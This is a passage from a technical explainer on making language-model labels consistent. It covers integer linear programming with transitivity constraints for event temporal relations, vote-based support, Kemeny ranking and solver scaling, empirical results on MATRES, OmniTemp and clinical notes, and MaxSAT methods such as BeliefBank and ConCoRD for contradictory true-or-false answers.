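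The table's entries also depend on how each label is defined. The six-label scheme has to merge or drop some of the 13 possible relations between two time intervals. Suppose a strike began before a storm and ended during it, and the storm included a power cut. If "before" covers only events that ended before the other began, it doesn't describe the strike and the storm, and "before" followed by "includes" always gives "before". *Joint Reasoning* uses a broader definition that covers partial overlaps. Under that definition, the strike was "before" the storm but may have included the power cut, so the table must permit both "before" and "includes" between the strike and the power cut. *Joint Reasoning* notes that the choice of definition hardly matters to a system that labels one pair at a time, but it changes the constraints when a program labels all the pairs together.

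### The difficulty with "vague"

The label "vague" means that a text doesn't establish how two events relate in time. *A Structured Learning Approach* notes that if a sentence establishes that one event came before another, nothing about other events changes that. But a pair that is vague in one sentence may become definite once the rest of the text connects the two events. Datasets also often use "vague" for pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

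In the table, "vague" means that the other labels do not determine the order. Suppose A is before B, and the pair B and C is vague. C can't be before A, because C would then also be before B, and that pair would no longer be vague. Han, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Structured Neural Network for Event Temporal Relation Extraction*, write that A and C could have any relation, but the published table allows fewer. They are right, though, that vague labels weaken the constraints. About 43% of the pairs in one of their datasets were vague, which they suggest is one reason the constraints brought no statistically significant improvement there.

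Changing one label to "vague" can't remove a cycle. If A is before B and C is before A, then C must be before B, so "vague" is not permitted for B and C. The program would have to change two of the three labels to "vague", whereas reversing one label is enough to remove the cycle. It will choose "vague" only if that label has enough support.

Ning, Feng and Roth took a different approach after finding that their constraints slightly lowered F1 when the system also had to detect vague pairs. Their solver chose only definite labels. A second step then changed a label to "vague" if the classifier's scores for the pair were nearly even, as measured by

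Σᵣ f(r) log(M · f(r)),

where f(r) is the score for label r and M is the number of possible labels. With two labels and natural logarithms, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.37. Values up to a chosen threshold become "vague".

This step cannot create a cycle, because it only removes definite labels. But it can leave A before B and B before C while labeling the pair A and C vague, a combination the later table forbids.

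### Where the support comes from

In the 2017 and 2018 programs, the support for each label of a pair was a softmax score from a classifier trained on labelled text. The classifiers used features such as tense and the distance between the two words. Han and colleagues replaced these hand-made features with a neural network and kept the objective and the constraints.

The score for each label can also draw on general knowledge about the order in which events usually happen. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Temporal Relation Extraction with a Globally Acquired Statistical Resource*, ran an automatic system on more than a million *New York Times* articles to count how often one kind of event came before another. When "die" appeared earlier in the text than "explode", the system labelled the death as earlier 14% of the time and as later 83% of the time. They added half of each frequency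 to the classifier's score. If a classifier gave "before" 0.55 and "after" 0.40 for such a pair, the totals would be 0.62 and 0.82, so "after" would have the higher score. The frequencies count against the right label when a story departs from the usual pattern, and they include the automatic system's own mistakes.

With a large language model, developers can use each label's frequency across several runs as its support. Eirew and colleagues ran the same prompt five times. If four runs return "before" and one returns "vague", the support is 0.8 for "before", 0.2 for "vague" and 0 for the other labels. The raw vote counts would select the same set of labels, because dividing them all by the number of runs doesn't change which set scores highest.

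The probabilities that a language model assigns to each label are another possible source, and they require only one run. But when the model reasons before answering, these probabilities can be close to 1 for almost every label it writes, as they were for option letters in Bahuguna's data. The solver then has little basis for choosing between labels.

The objective can add the labels' probabilities or the logarithms of those probabilities. Ning and colleagues add probabilities, which gives the permitted set with the highest expected number of correct labels if the probabilities are accurate. Roth and Yih add logarithms, as do Chen and colleagues in AbsCon. This gives the permitted set that is most likely to be entirely correct if the probabilities are accurate and the labels are independent before the rules apply.

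Adding probabilities and adding their logarithms can give different results. Suppose a program with two possible labels per pair can remove a contradiction by reversing either one label that has probability 0.99 or two labels that have probability 0.8 each. If the program adds probabilities, the first change lowers the total by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second lowers it by 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, so the program reverses the single confident label. If it adds natural logarithms, the reductions are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 and 2 × log(0.8/0.2) = 2.8, so it reverses the other two. Using logarithms therefore makes the program more reluctant to reverse confident labels, including wrong ones. A label that no run chose would have a support of log 0, which is minus infinity, so a program that uses run frequencies has to replace zero with a small positive number or exclude the label.

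### What a single run leaves out

If a developer has only one run and no probabilities, the predicted label for each pair gets a support of 1 and every other label gets 0. The program then finds the permitted set of labels that changes the fewest predictions. It treats a label that the model would give in every run the same as one that it would give in slightly more than half. If it has to replace a label, it can't favor the model's second choice, because all the permitted alternatives have equal support.

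Labels involving other events can break a tie between repairs. In the circle A before B, B before C, and C before A, reversing any one label is an equally good repair. If the same run also puts A before D, B before D, and D before C, only the order A, B, D, C agrees with five of the six labels. The solver therefore reverses "C before A", the only label that lies on every cycle.

Enforcing transitivity and symmetry corrects the model's errors if they are scattered. When several labels share the same mistake, the solver may change the one correct label to match them.

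### The seven-run example

For the seven runs that produced a cycle, the total for each of the six possible orders is the sum of the votes for its three labels.

| Order | A–B votes | B–C votes | A–C votes | Total out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

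The majority labels have 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 votes, but they break the rules. The permitted order with the most votes is A, B, C, which has 13. If the majority labels had obeyed the rules, the solver would have returned them unchanged, because no other set could have had more votes.

The solver can return a consistent result despite the List–Pettit theorem because it does not satisfy systematicity. Although "C before A" has a majority, the solver rejects it because of the votes on the other two pairs.

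### When two orders tie

Now suppose there are five runs: two give the order A, B, C; one gives B, C, A; and two give C, A, B. The votes are 4 to 1 for A before B, 3 to 2 for B before C, and 3 to 2 for C before A. The order A, B, C agrees with 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 15 votes. The order C, A, B also agrees with 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and no other order agrees with more than 8.

Both answers are optimal, so which one the solver returns is arbitrary and may depend, for example, on the order in which the program lists its variables. Ties are more likely with few runs because the support can take only a few values.

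A developer can check for a tie by solving the problem again with an extra constraint that excludes the first answer. If the solver first returns A, B, C, that constraint is

x(A, B, before) + x(B, C, before) + x(A, C, before) ≤ 2.

If the second answer has the same total, the votes give no reason to prefer either one. Here, A comes before B in both tied orders, which differ only in whether C comes first or last. More runs may break the tie. If they don't, reporting "A before B" and leaving the position of C open is more informative than presenting either order as the result.

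### Kemeny ranking

When the only labels are "before" and "after" and each run gives a complete order, this program is the same as *Kemeny ranking*, a voting method that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Kemeny ranking chooses the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, which here are the runs. In the seven-run example, the order A, B, C agrees with 13 of the 21 pairwise votes and disagrees with 8. These two counts add up to 21 for any order, so the order with the most agreements also has the fewest disagreements.

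Unlike choosing the closest run, Kemeny ranking considers every possible order, including ones that no run produced. Kemeny ranking recovers the true order in the earlier example, where three runs each reversed a different adjacent pair of six events. ILP extends the method to more labels and to runs that contain contradictions.

### How large the problem gets

If the program stores each pair once, 18 events and four labels give 153 pairs and 153 × 4 = 612 variables. The events form 18 × 17 × 16 / 6 = 816 triples. Two pairs in a triple share an event, which can be any of the three. Of the 16 ways to label those two pairs, 13 restrict the label of the third pair, so each triple needs 3 × 13 = 39 transitivity constraints, and the whole program needs 816 × 39 = 31,824.

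| Events | Pairs | Variables | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 153 | 612 | 816 |
| 36 | 630 | 2,520 | 7,140 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 19,800 | 161,700 |

The number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of events, so doubling the events from 18 to 36 multiplies the triples by almost nine. The number of possible label sets grows much faster. For 18 events there are 4¹⁵³, or about 10⁹², before any rules apply.

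ILP is NP-hard in general. The version with only "before" and "after" is also NP-hard, because it is the minimum feedback arc set problem with each arrow weighted by its support. Solvers can still often find the best answer without examining most of the possibilities.

Solvers usually begin with a *relaxation*, which lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1 and is much easier to solve. The relaxation permits every answer that the original problem does, so its optimal total is at least as high. If its best answer contains only zeros and ones, that answer is also the best one for the original problem.

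In the seven-run example, let a, b and c be the variables for "A before B", "B before C" and "A before C". The total number of votes is

5a + 2(1 − a) + 5b + 2(1 − b) + 3c + 4(1 − c) = 8 + 3a + 3b − c.

Transitivity requires a + b − c ≤ 1, so c is at least a + b − 1. The total is therefore at most 9 + 2a + 2b, which cannot exceed 13. The order A, B, C reaches 13, so it is optimal, and we can conclude this without comparing the six orders.

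If the relaxation gives a fractional value, such as 0.5 for "A before B", simply rounding it may break a rule. Roth and Yih describe two better methods:

- *Branch and bound* splits the problem in two, with the variable fixed at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other. If the solver has already found a permitted set with a total of 120, and the relaxation shows that one branch can reach at most 119, the solver discards that branch.
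- *Cutting planes* are extra constraints that exclude the fractional answer but keep the best whole-number answer. The solver adds them and tries again.

Roth and Yih's relaxation gave whole-number answers in every one of thousands of cases, although no theorem guaranteed this. Their rules restricted which types of name a relation could connect, so the result doesn't show that the relaxation will also give whole-number answers under the transitivity rules for events.

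The solver added little time at the sizes that Eirew and colleagues tested. With Gurobi, a commercial solver, the version with constraints took only about four seconds longer than majority voting on stories with up to 18 events. They also sampled 18 events from each document in a dataset that averages almost 50, to fit the language model's context window and reduce its cost, not because the solver was too slow.

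Ning, Wu and colleagues processed the *New York Times* articles with a greedy method instead of ILP because it was faster. It labelled the pairs within each sentence first, then the pairs in neighbouring sentences. After each new label, it filled in every other label that followed from the ones already chosen. This method also avoids contradictions, but it never changes an earlier label, so one mistake can spread to many other pairs.

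### What the solver guarantees

When a solver reports an optimal answer, its labels obey every rule in the program, and no other set of labels that obeys the rules has more total support. If the solver reaches a time limit first, it may return a set that obeys the rules but might not have the most support. The solver cannot check whether the labels are true.

The constraints can correct mistakes. In an example from Han and colleagues, officials in a news report filed objections in court, claiming that Security Council resolutions overruled an earlier convention. Their model first labelled the overruling as before the filing and the filing as simultaneous with the claiming, but the overruling as after the claiming. With the constraints, it changed the last label to "before", which matches the human annotation. The rules would also have permitted other repairs, such as putting the overruling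 after the filing, but the model scored the correct one highest.

Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. *Joint Reasoning* also labels causes and effects, and it requires each cause to come before its effect, but 8.1% of the causal links in its own data break this rule. For example, a television host prepares for her first show because she is going to present it, so the annotators treated the later event as the cause. The solver cannot give both correct labels in such cases. The rule was still useful on average. When the program labelled time and cause together, the accuracy of the causal labels rose from 70.5% to 77.3%.

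Even with correct rules, one confident error can outweigh several correct but less certain labels. Suppose four events happened in the order A, B, C, D, but a news report opens with D. A developer asks a model about each pair in a separate prompt and runs each prompt ten times. The model wrongly puts D before A all ten times.

| Correct label | Votes for it | Majority label | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|---|
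| A before B | 8 of 10 | A before B | A before B |
| A before C | 8 of 10 | A before C | A before C |
| B before C | 8 of 10 | B before C | B before C |
| B before D | 6 of 10 | B before D | D before B |
| C before D | 6 of 10 | C before D | D before C |
| A before D | 0 of 10 | D before A | D before A |

The true order has 8 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 0 = 36 votes. The order D, A, B, C has 8 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 42, more than any other, so the solver chooses it. The majority votes contradicted one another but were right on five of the six pairs. The solver keeps the wrong label and reverses two correct ones, leaving only three pairs right.

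If these votes reflect the model's real probabilities, more runs will only make the wrong order more likely to win. A different prompt might help, such as one that has the model work out the date of each event before comparing them.

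## What the constraints do to accuracy and cost when ordering events

A solver can make any set of labels consistent, but checking whether it makes them more accurate requires comparing them with human labels. Eirew and colleagues did this in a February 2025 preprint. They first had GPT-4o label every pair of events in a story in a single run, then pooled five runs of the same prompt and took a majority vote on each pair. Finally, they replaced the vote with ILP, which enforced symmetry and transitivity. Scoring the labels at each stage separates the effect of voting from the effect of the constraints.

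### The test stories

In two widely used collections of news articles, MATRES and TB-Dense, annotators labelled only pairs of events in the same sentence or in neighbouring ones. This left out nearly four-fifths of the possible pairs in an average article. Eirew and colleagues tested whether transitivity could fill the gaps and found that most of the labels it added were also for events close together in the text.

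They therefore built a new collection, OmniTemp, from 30 news summaries of about 500 words each. Software marked about 60 events per summary. Three students chose the 15 to 18 most important ones and labelled every pair as "before", "after", "equal" or "vague", considering only when each event started. They left out events that had not happened, such as plans and hopes. Each pair received the majority label, and pairs on which the students disagreed became "vague". The work took 85 hours and produced 3,483 labelled pairs, 13% of them vague. The first ten summaries, with 1,082 pairs, formed the test set.

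The fourth collection, NT-6, covers the same articles as TB-Dense but has labels for every pair among the 18 events sampled from each article. Both collections use six labels, adding "includes" and "is included" to the four in MATRES and OmniTemp.

### What each step added

The preprint gives these F1 scores for GPT-4o. The one-run scores are averages over five runs, with their standard deviations.

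| Collection | One run | Vote of five | Five runs with constraints | Gain from voting | Further gain from constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | 58.4 ± 2.4 | 58.0 | 63.0 | −0.4 | +5.0 |
| TB-Dense | 39.1 ± 0.7 | 39.3 | 42.8 | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| NT-6 | 52.2 ± 2.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| OmniTemp | 68.5 ± 1.0 | 72.4 | 74.5 | +3.9 | +2.1 |

On these figures, voting barely changed the scores on MATRES and TB-Dense, and on average the constraints added nearly twice as much as voting. But Eirew and colleagues revised several scores when they published the paper in November 2025. Voting now scored 60.1 on MATRES, 41.2 on TB-Dense and 71.0 on OmniTemp, and the constrained score on OmniTemp fell to 73.6. They also repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The gains in the published version are as follows.

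| Collection | GPT-4o, voting | GPT-4o, constraints | DeepSeek-R1, voting | DeepSeek-R1, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | +1.7 | +2.9 | +2.2 | +5.2 |
| TB-Dense | +2.1 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| NT-6 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| OmniTemp | +2.5 | +2.6 | +4.1 | +0.5 |

On average across the four collections, the constraints added about 2.5 points for each model. Voting added about as much, with gains of 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

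A change to the prompt helped as much as either step on some of the stories. In all the results above, the model first wrote a short account of the timeline in prose and then labelled the pairs. Without that account, GPT-4o's one-run score fell from 68.5 to 62.3 on OmniTemp but rose slightly, to 59.0, on MATRES.

### How reliable the gains are

Each score for voting or constraints comes from a single evaluation, because repeating these experiments would have cost more. The one-run scores give some idea of the random variation. The total gain from one run to the constrained result is about twice the standard deviation of those scores on MATRES and NT-6, and at least five times on TB-Dense and OmniTemp, so the whole procedure probably improves F1.

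It is less certain how much of the gain comes from voting and how much from the constraints. The vote's score on MATRES changed by 2.1 points between the two versions of the paper, which is more than some of the gains in the second table. It is also unclear whether the vote and the solver used the same five runs. If they didn't, part of the difference between their scores is due to random variation in the sampling.

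The constraints raised F1 in all eight published comparisons. Chance would rarely produce that result if the comparisons were independent, but they overlap, since TB-Dense and NT-6 cover the same articles and both models labelled the same stories.

The scores also don't show how the constraints helped. The researchers report only F1 for this step, and their version of F1 gives no credit for a correct "vague". The solver could have raised the score by reversing wrong labels or by replacing "vague" with a definite label.

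### Contradictions, time and money

The preprint also gives averages per OmniTemp summary for GPT-4o. The first row shows an older method that handles each pair of events separately, prompting the model about one relation at a time until it answers "yes".

| Method | F1 | Contradictions | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately | 67.2 | 29 | 420 | $0.70 |
| All pairs in one run, timeline first | 68.5 | 7 | 70 | $0.03 |
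| Vote of five runs | 72.4 | 9 | 350 | $0.15 |
| Five runs with constraints | 74.5 | 0 | 354 | $0.15 |

Sampling accounts for almost all the time and cost. Four extra runs added 280 seconds and $0.12, while the solver added four seconds. The total of 350 seconds is five times the 70 seconds per run, which suggests that the samples were run one after another.

Voting slightly increased the number of contradictions in this table but reduced it in the published version, which reports 157 contradictions per summary for one run, 128 for the vote and none with the constraints. A test summary has only about 108 pairs, so the published count must include some pairs more than once. By this count, voting reduced contradictions on all four collections for both models, though GPT-4o's average on NT-6 fell only from 309 to 305.

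The number of contradictions doesn't predict how much the constraints will help. The solver removed 305 contradictions per article from GPT-4o's votes on NT-6 and raised F1 by 2.8 points, but it removed only 58 from DeepSeek-R1's votes on MATRES and raised F1 by 5.2 points.

Prompting methods that produce more accurate labels can also produce more contradictions. Meir and Bar (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Encoder Models Maintain Both High Accuracy and Consistency*, tested 36 combinations of model and prompt on MATRES, with a vote of five runs for each. They found a correlation of 0.64 between the F1 score and the share of articles whose labels contained a cycle. They suggest that a cautious model commits to fewer labels, so it has fewer chances to be right or to form a cycle. When the prompt allowed the answer "vague", accuracy fell by an average of 18% and the number of articles with cycles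 by 37%.

Labelling each pair separately is sometimes more accurate than labelling all pairs at once. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.3 on MATRES and 50.8 on TB-Dense when it considered each pair separately, compared with 66.4 and 49.0 for five pooled all-at-once runs with constraints. The pooled runs did better on NT-6 and OmniTemp. For the OmniTemp test set, they cost about $3 and took about 86 minutes, compared with $16 and almost 11 hours for separate labelling.

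### The same constraints on a trained model

Eirew and colleagues also applied the constraints to a smaller 2023 model, trained on human labels, that classified one pair of events at a time. F1 fell from 80.6 to 79.2 on MATRES but rose on the other three collections, from 55.2 to 55.8 on TB-Dense, from 64.9 to 65.6 on NT-6, and from 78.7 to 80.7 on OmniTemp.

Only the gain on OmniTemp is as large as those for GPT-4o. The published version omits constrained scores for MATRES and TB-Dense, reporting that the constraints did not improve results there. It also replaces the unconstrained scores with the model developers' higher ones, 82.7 on MATRES and 65.0 on TB-Dense. The preprint's small gain on TB-Dense therefore came from a retrained copy of the model that scored almost ten points below the original.

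*Consistent Discourse-level Temporal Relation Extraction Using Large Language Models* (Fan and Strube, 2025) reports a 2021 result in which adding ILP to another trained classifier lowered F1 from 39.9 to 39.2. The share of event triples that obeyed the rules rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. A program that enforced transitivity on all of those triples would have reached 100%, so the 2021 system can't have applied every rule that the measure checks.

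Fan and Strube argue that ILP doesn't directly suit language models, because it needs a probability for every label and the models produce sentences. They trained Llama models to label events instead of using frequencies from several runs. They then found the contradictions in the models' predictions and trained the models again on prompts that pointed these out without giving the right answers. On the same collection as the 2021 system, their 70-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 57.9, with 93.6% of triples consistent. They also changed the prompt and the way they selected text for each pair, so the second round of training doesn't account for the whole result. The second round used the test documents, so the method needs further training for each new set of texts.

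*Large Temporal Models* (2025) describes another model trained to label all the pairs in a document at once. It achieved the best results so far on MATRES and OmniTemp, with fewer contradictions than earlier methods.

On another of Fan and Strube's collections, always giving the most common label is 100% consistent and has an F1 of 84.8. Their best model had an F1 of 91.9 and was 92.7% consistent.

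### A counterexample from clinical notes

An earlier study, *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (Kougia, Sedova and colleagues, 2024), found that constraints could make a language model's labels much less accurate. Five models had to order events in hospital discharge summaries. For each pair of events, the model answered five yes-or-no questions, one for each possible relation, so it could say "yes" to several incompatible relations or to none.

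The researchers applied ILP to two set-ups of Llama 2 70B, one with all five questions in a single prompt and one where the model answered each question separately.

| Measure | Questions together | Questions separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with exactly one "yes" | 71.7% | 30.6% |
| Triples obeying transitivity before ILP | 82.4% | 60.4% |
| Precision before and after ILP | 0.366, 0.366 | 0.549, 0.549 |
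| Recall before and after ILP | 0.371, 0.366 | 0.710, 0.549 |
| F1 before and after ILP | 0.367, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.549 |

The less consistent set-up was much more accurate, both before and after ILP repaired the answers. ILP removed every violation from both set-ups, but it lowered F1 by 0.066 when the model answered the questions separately and barely changed F1 when the model answered them together.

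Much of that loss may come from keeping only one label per pair, rather than from transitivity. With separate questions, 59% of the pairs had more than one "yes", and each extra answer gave the model another chance to include the right label. Suppose a model gives two labels to each of ten pairs, and one of the two is always right. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If a program applies no rule about time and just keeps one label per pair at random, it will keep the right one for five pairs on average, which makes precision, recall and F1 all 0.5.

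The results for the separate questions follow this pattern, with unchanged precision and lower recall. After ILP, the three scores are equal because each pair has exactly one predicted label and one human label. To isolate the effect of transitivity, the researchers would need to reduce each pair to one label, score the result, and then apply the other rules. They don't report this comparison.

The solver also had little information for choosing between labels. Kougia and colleagues gave each label a weight of 1 if the model had said "yes" and 0.2 if it had not, so two "yes" answers for the same pair counted equally, however confident the model was in each. In one of their examples, the model got the first two labels of a triple right, but the solver changed both, leaving only one of the three labels correct.

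The paper's table of inverse relations contains an error that could also matter. It lists "includes" and "is included" each as its own inverse, although by the paper's own definitions they are inverses of each other. Suppose a hospital stay includes both a fever and a scan. Under the printed table, "the stay includes the fever" implies "the fever includes the stay". Since the stay includes the scan, transitivity would then force the fever to include the scan, even though the fever may have ended before the scan began.

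The mistake in the inverse table may be in the paper but not in the program. Another printed formula, read literally, would allow only one label in the whole dataset, and the program clearly did not apply that formula as written. If the program used the inverse table as printed, some of the lost accuracy could come from a faulty rule.

### Repairing a single run from newer models

The closest test on newer models is the October 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues. Their solver looked for a timeline that agreed with as many of a model's labels as possible, but it had only one run per story. One version of the test used one label per pair of events. The other also used the model's answer for the reverse direction, giving up to two votes per pair.

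The repair raised accuracy over all pairs by 5.8 to 13.9 percentage points for the four main models, but almost all of this gain came from filling in missing labels. The models had to write their labels as a large grid, and the researchers' software discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols. The solver then assigned a label to every missing pair, and many of those labels were right because a few relations are so common.

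Filling every blank with "before" gave higher accuracy than the solver's repair for all four models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy was 45.2% with the blanks counted as wrong, 59.1% after the solver's repair and 70.2% with "before" in every blank.

On pairs that the models had labelled, the repair changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The largest change was for Qwen3.7-Flash, whose accuracy rose from 58.5% to 61.0% when the solver used both directions. DeepSeek's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, and its labels contained few contradictions to begin with. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's labels contained many more, but when the solver used one label per pair, it corrected 351 wrong labels and made 371 correct ones wrong.

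The researchers also tested whether the labels around an error were good enough to correct it. For each pair of events, they looked for a third event whose relations to both had been labelled correctly by the model and together implied the right answer. Such an event existed for 78.1% of the pairs that DeepSeek got right, but for only 4.1% of those it got wrong. Errors therefore tend to cluster, leaving a solver few correct labels with which to fix them. Part of this clustering comes from the output format, because blanks count as errors and a discarded row leaves many blanks for the same event.

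### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their results can't identify a single cause.

| Labels | Support for each label | Effect of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on news | Share of five runs | F1 rose by 0.5 to 5.2 points compared with voting |
| Trained model on news | Scores from the model | F1 changed by −1.4 to +2.0 points |
| Llama 2 on clinical notes | 1 for "yes", 0.2 otherwise | F1 fell by 0.1 and 6.6 points |
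| Four newer models on short narratives | One or two votes per pair | Accuracy on answered pairs changed by at most 2.5 points |

The table fits the idea that a solver needs a measure of how uncertain each label is. With language models, the solver worked best when it had frequencies from five runs, and it did little or did harm when it had only one set of answers. Sakhawat and colleagues similarly write that without scores for each label "a solver has little to work with".

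An experiment by Eirew and colleagues provides some direct evidence for this explanation. As they gave the solver more GPT-4o runs, F1 rose and then levelled off at about five runs on most collections. But more runs also make the majority labels more accurate, so this doesn't prove that frequencies help the solver choose better repairs. A cleaner test would run the solver twice on the same majority labels, once with their frequencies and once with equal weights.

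The difference in model quality is another possible explanation, since Llama 2 is much weaker than GPT-4o. Eirew and colleagues applied the full procedure to several other models, and on OmniTemp its F1 ranged from 44.3 for Llama 3.3 70B to 79.2 for DeepSeek-R1. They don't give the voting scores for the weaker models, so the effect of the constraints on those models is unknown.

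## Repairing contradictory true-or-false answers with a logic solver

Many contradictions don't involve the order of events. For example, a model may answer that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Each answer marks a statement as true, false, or, if the available information doesn't settle it, unknown. A logic solver can enforce any rules about these statements that logic can express, much as ILP enforces transitivity.

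### Satisfiability and minimal conflicts

A set of statements is *satisfiable* if they can all be true together. "Ann or Ben came" and "Ann did not come" are satisfiable, because both are true if only Ben came. Adding "Ben did not come" makes the set unsatisfiable. A logic solver either finds a combination of basic facts that makes every statement true or proves that none exists.

A *minimal inconsistent subset* is a group of statements that cannot all be true, but if any one is removed, the rest can all be true. The three statements about Ann and Ben are an example. Every pair is compatible, so checking them two at a time would not reveal the contradiction.

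Larger conflicts can be even harder to spot. Suppose four people are in three rooms, and for each pair of people there is a statement that the two are in different rooms. Any five of these six statements can be true together, but all six cannot. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use this construction, with any number of people and one fewer room than people, to prove that pairwise checks can't guarantee consistency.

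### Choosing which answers to flip

A satisfiability check detects a conflict but doesn't resolve it. *Weighted MaxSAT* gives each statement a weight, then marks each fact true or false so that the total weight of the violated statements is as small as possible.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) weights each answer by the model's confidence in it, and also gives weights to the rules. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "a poodle is a dog" has weight 0.9, and the rule "if it is a dog, it has a tail" has weight 0.8. If the model also answered, with confidence 0.6, that a poodle has no tail, its answers would violate the rule.

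| Choice | What it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | The rule | 0.8 |
| Decide that a poodle is not a dog | The first answer | 0.9 |
| Decide that a poodle has a tail | The second answer | 0.6 |

In the solver's solution, the poodle has a tail. If the model's confidence in the second answer had been 0.85, keeping both answers and breaking the rule would have had the lowest penalty. Breaking a rule makes sense when the rule has exceptions, but weighted MaxSAT therefore guarantees consistency only with rules whose weight is too high for the solver to break them.

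Kassner and colleagues tested the method on Macaw, the older model that denied that a sparrow has feet. They asked it about 85 animals and plants and applied 2,612 rules. F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%.

Macaw's errors were unusually easy to repair because nearly all of them were false "yes" answers, which often conflict with several true ones. Macaw answered "yes" to 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, it answered "yes" to a poodle being a bathroom. When it answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, rejecting "plant" would also have contradicted its answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". The solver also did better with more answers to compare. Its F1 was 72.3 after the first tenth of the questions and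 rose steadily from there, while the F1 of Macaw's original answers stayed near 69.

Weak evidence can also add up to a wrong repair. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules link those traits to cats, and together these rules outweighed a strong rule against calling a rat a cat.

The accuracy gain probably overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere. People labelled only some of the test facts. The researchers derived the rest from the same rules that the solver enforced, so the answer key was almost guaranteed to fit those rules.

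### Estimating the rules

Writing rules by hand limits the method to subjects that someone has prepared. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced them with the output of a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question and chooses one per question so as to maximise

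∏ p / (1 − p) × ∏ (1 − q).

The first product covers the chosen answers, each with probability p according to the question-answering model. The second product covers the relations those answers violate, each with confidence q according to the second model. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which a MaxSAT solver can handle.

In one example from the ConCoRD paper, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose "Tbilisi" has probability 0.9 for Georgia and 0.6 for Afghanistan, "Kabul" has the other 0.4 for Afghanistan, and the second model is 90% confident that the two "Tbilisi" answers conflict. Keeping both answers scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35, the product of their odds and the 10% chance that they don't conflict. Switching Afghanistan to "Kabul" removes the conflict and scores 9 × 0.67 = 6, so ConCoRD switches.

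On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. The hand-written rules gave higher consistency, at 93.4%, but an F1 of only 86.2. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering out low-confidence relations may work better than rigidly applying every prepared rule. These gains aren't directly comparable with those in the 2021 experiment because Macaw's starting F1 is much higher here, even though both experiments used the large version of the model.

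ConCoRD helped less on other tasks. On questions about images, it raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. It chose between each model's two most likely answers, so even perfect choices would have reached only 82.4% and 88.2%. ConCoRD also considers relations between only two statements at a time, so it would miss the conflict about Ann and Ben.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

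Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) applied a logic solver to newer models in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each with premises about a situation such as scheduling meetings or controlling access. They also wrote 2,450 sets of about five related questions. For each question, a model decides whether the premises make a statement true ("entailed"), make it false ("contradicted") or leave it open ("unknown").

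Their system handles one question at a time:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt asks the model to turn its answer into a logical commitment. "Entailed" commits it to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the opposite, and "unknown" commits it to nothing.
3. A solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far are satisfiable.
4. If they are not, the solver identifies a group of conflicting commitments, and the model proposes a revision. The system accepts the revision if it removes the conflict, and prefers to withdraw as few earlier commitments as possible.
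5. If two attempts fail, the system drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

For example, a model may label as true the statement that two meetings can overlap, and later the statement that every overlap respects the room's capacity, even though the premises imply that these two meetings together would exceed it. The solver finds the conflict, and the model changes its first answer to false.

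The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1. "Check only" skips the revision and changes a conflicting answer straight to "unknown".

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Reasoning before answering | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 runs | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

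Voting on each question separately did little to improve consistency, as Condorcet's paradox would suggest, but it gave the highest accuracy. For all five models compared, including DeepSeek-R1, check-and-repair was one point less accurate than voting. It was more accurate than direct answers by four points for Qwen2.5-72B and by five for the other four models.

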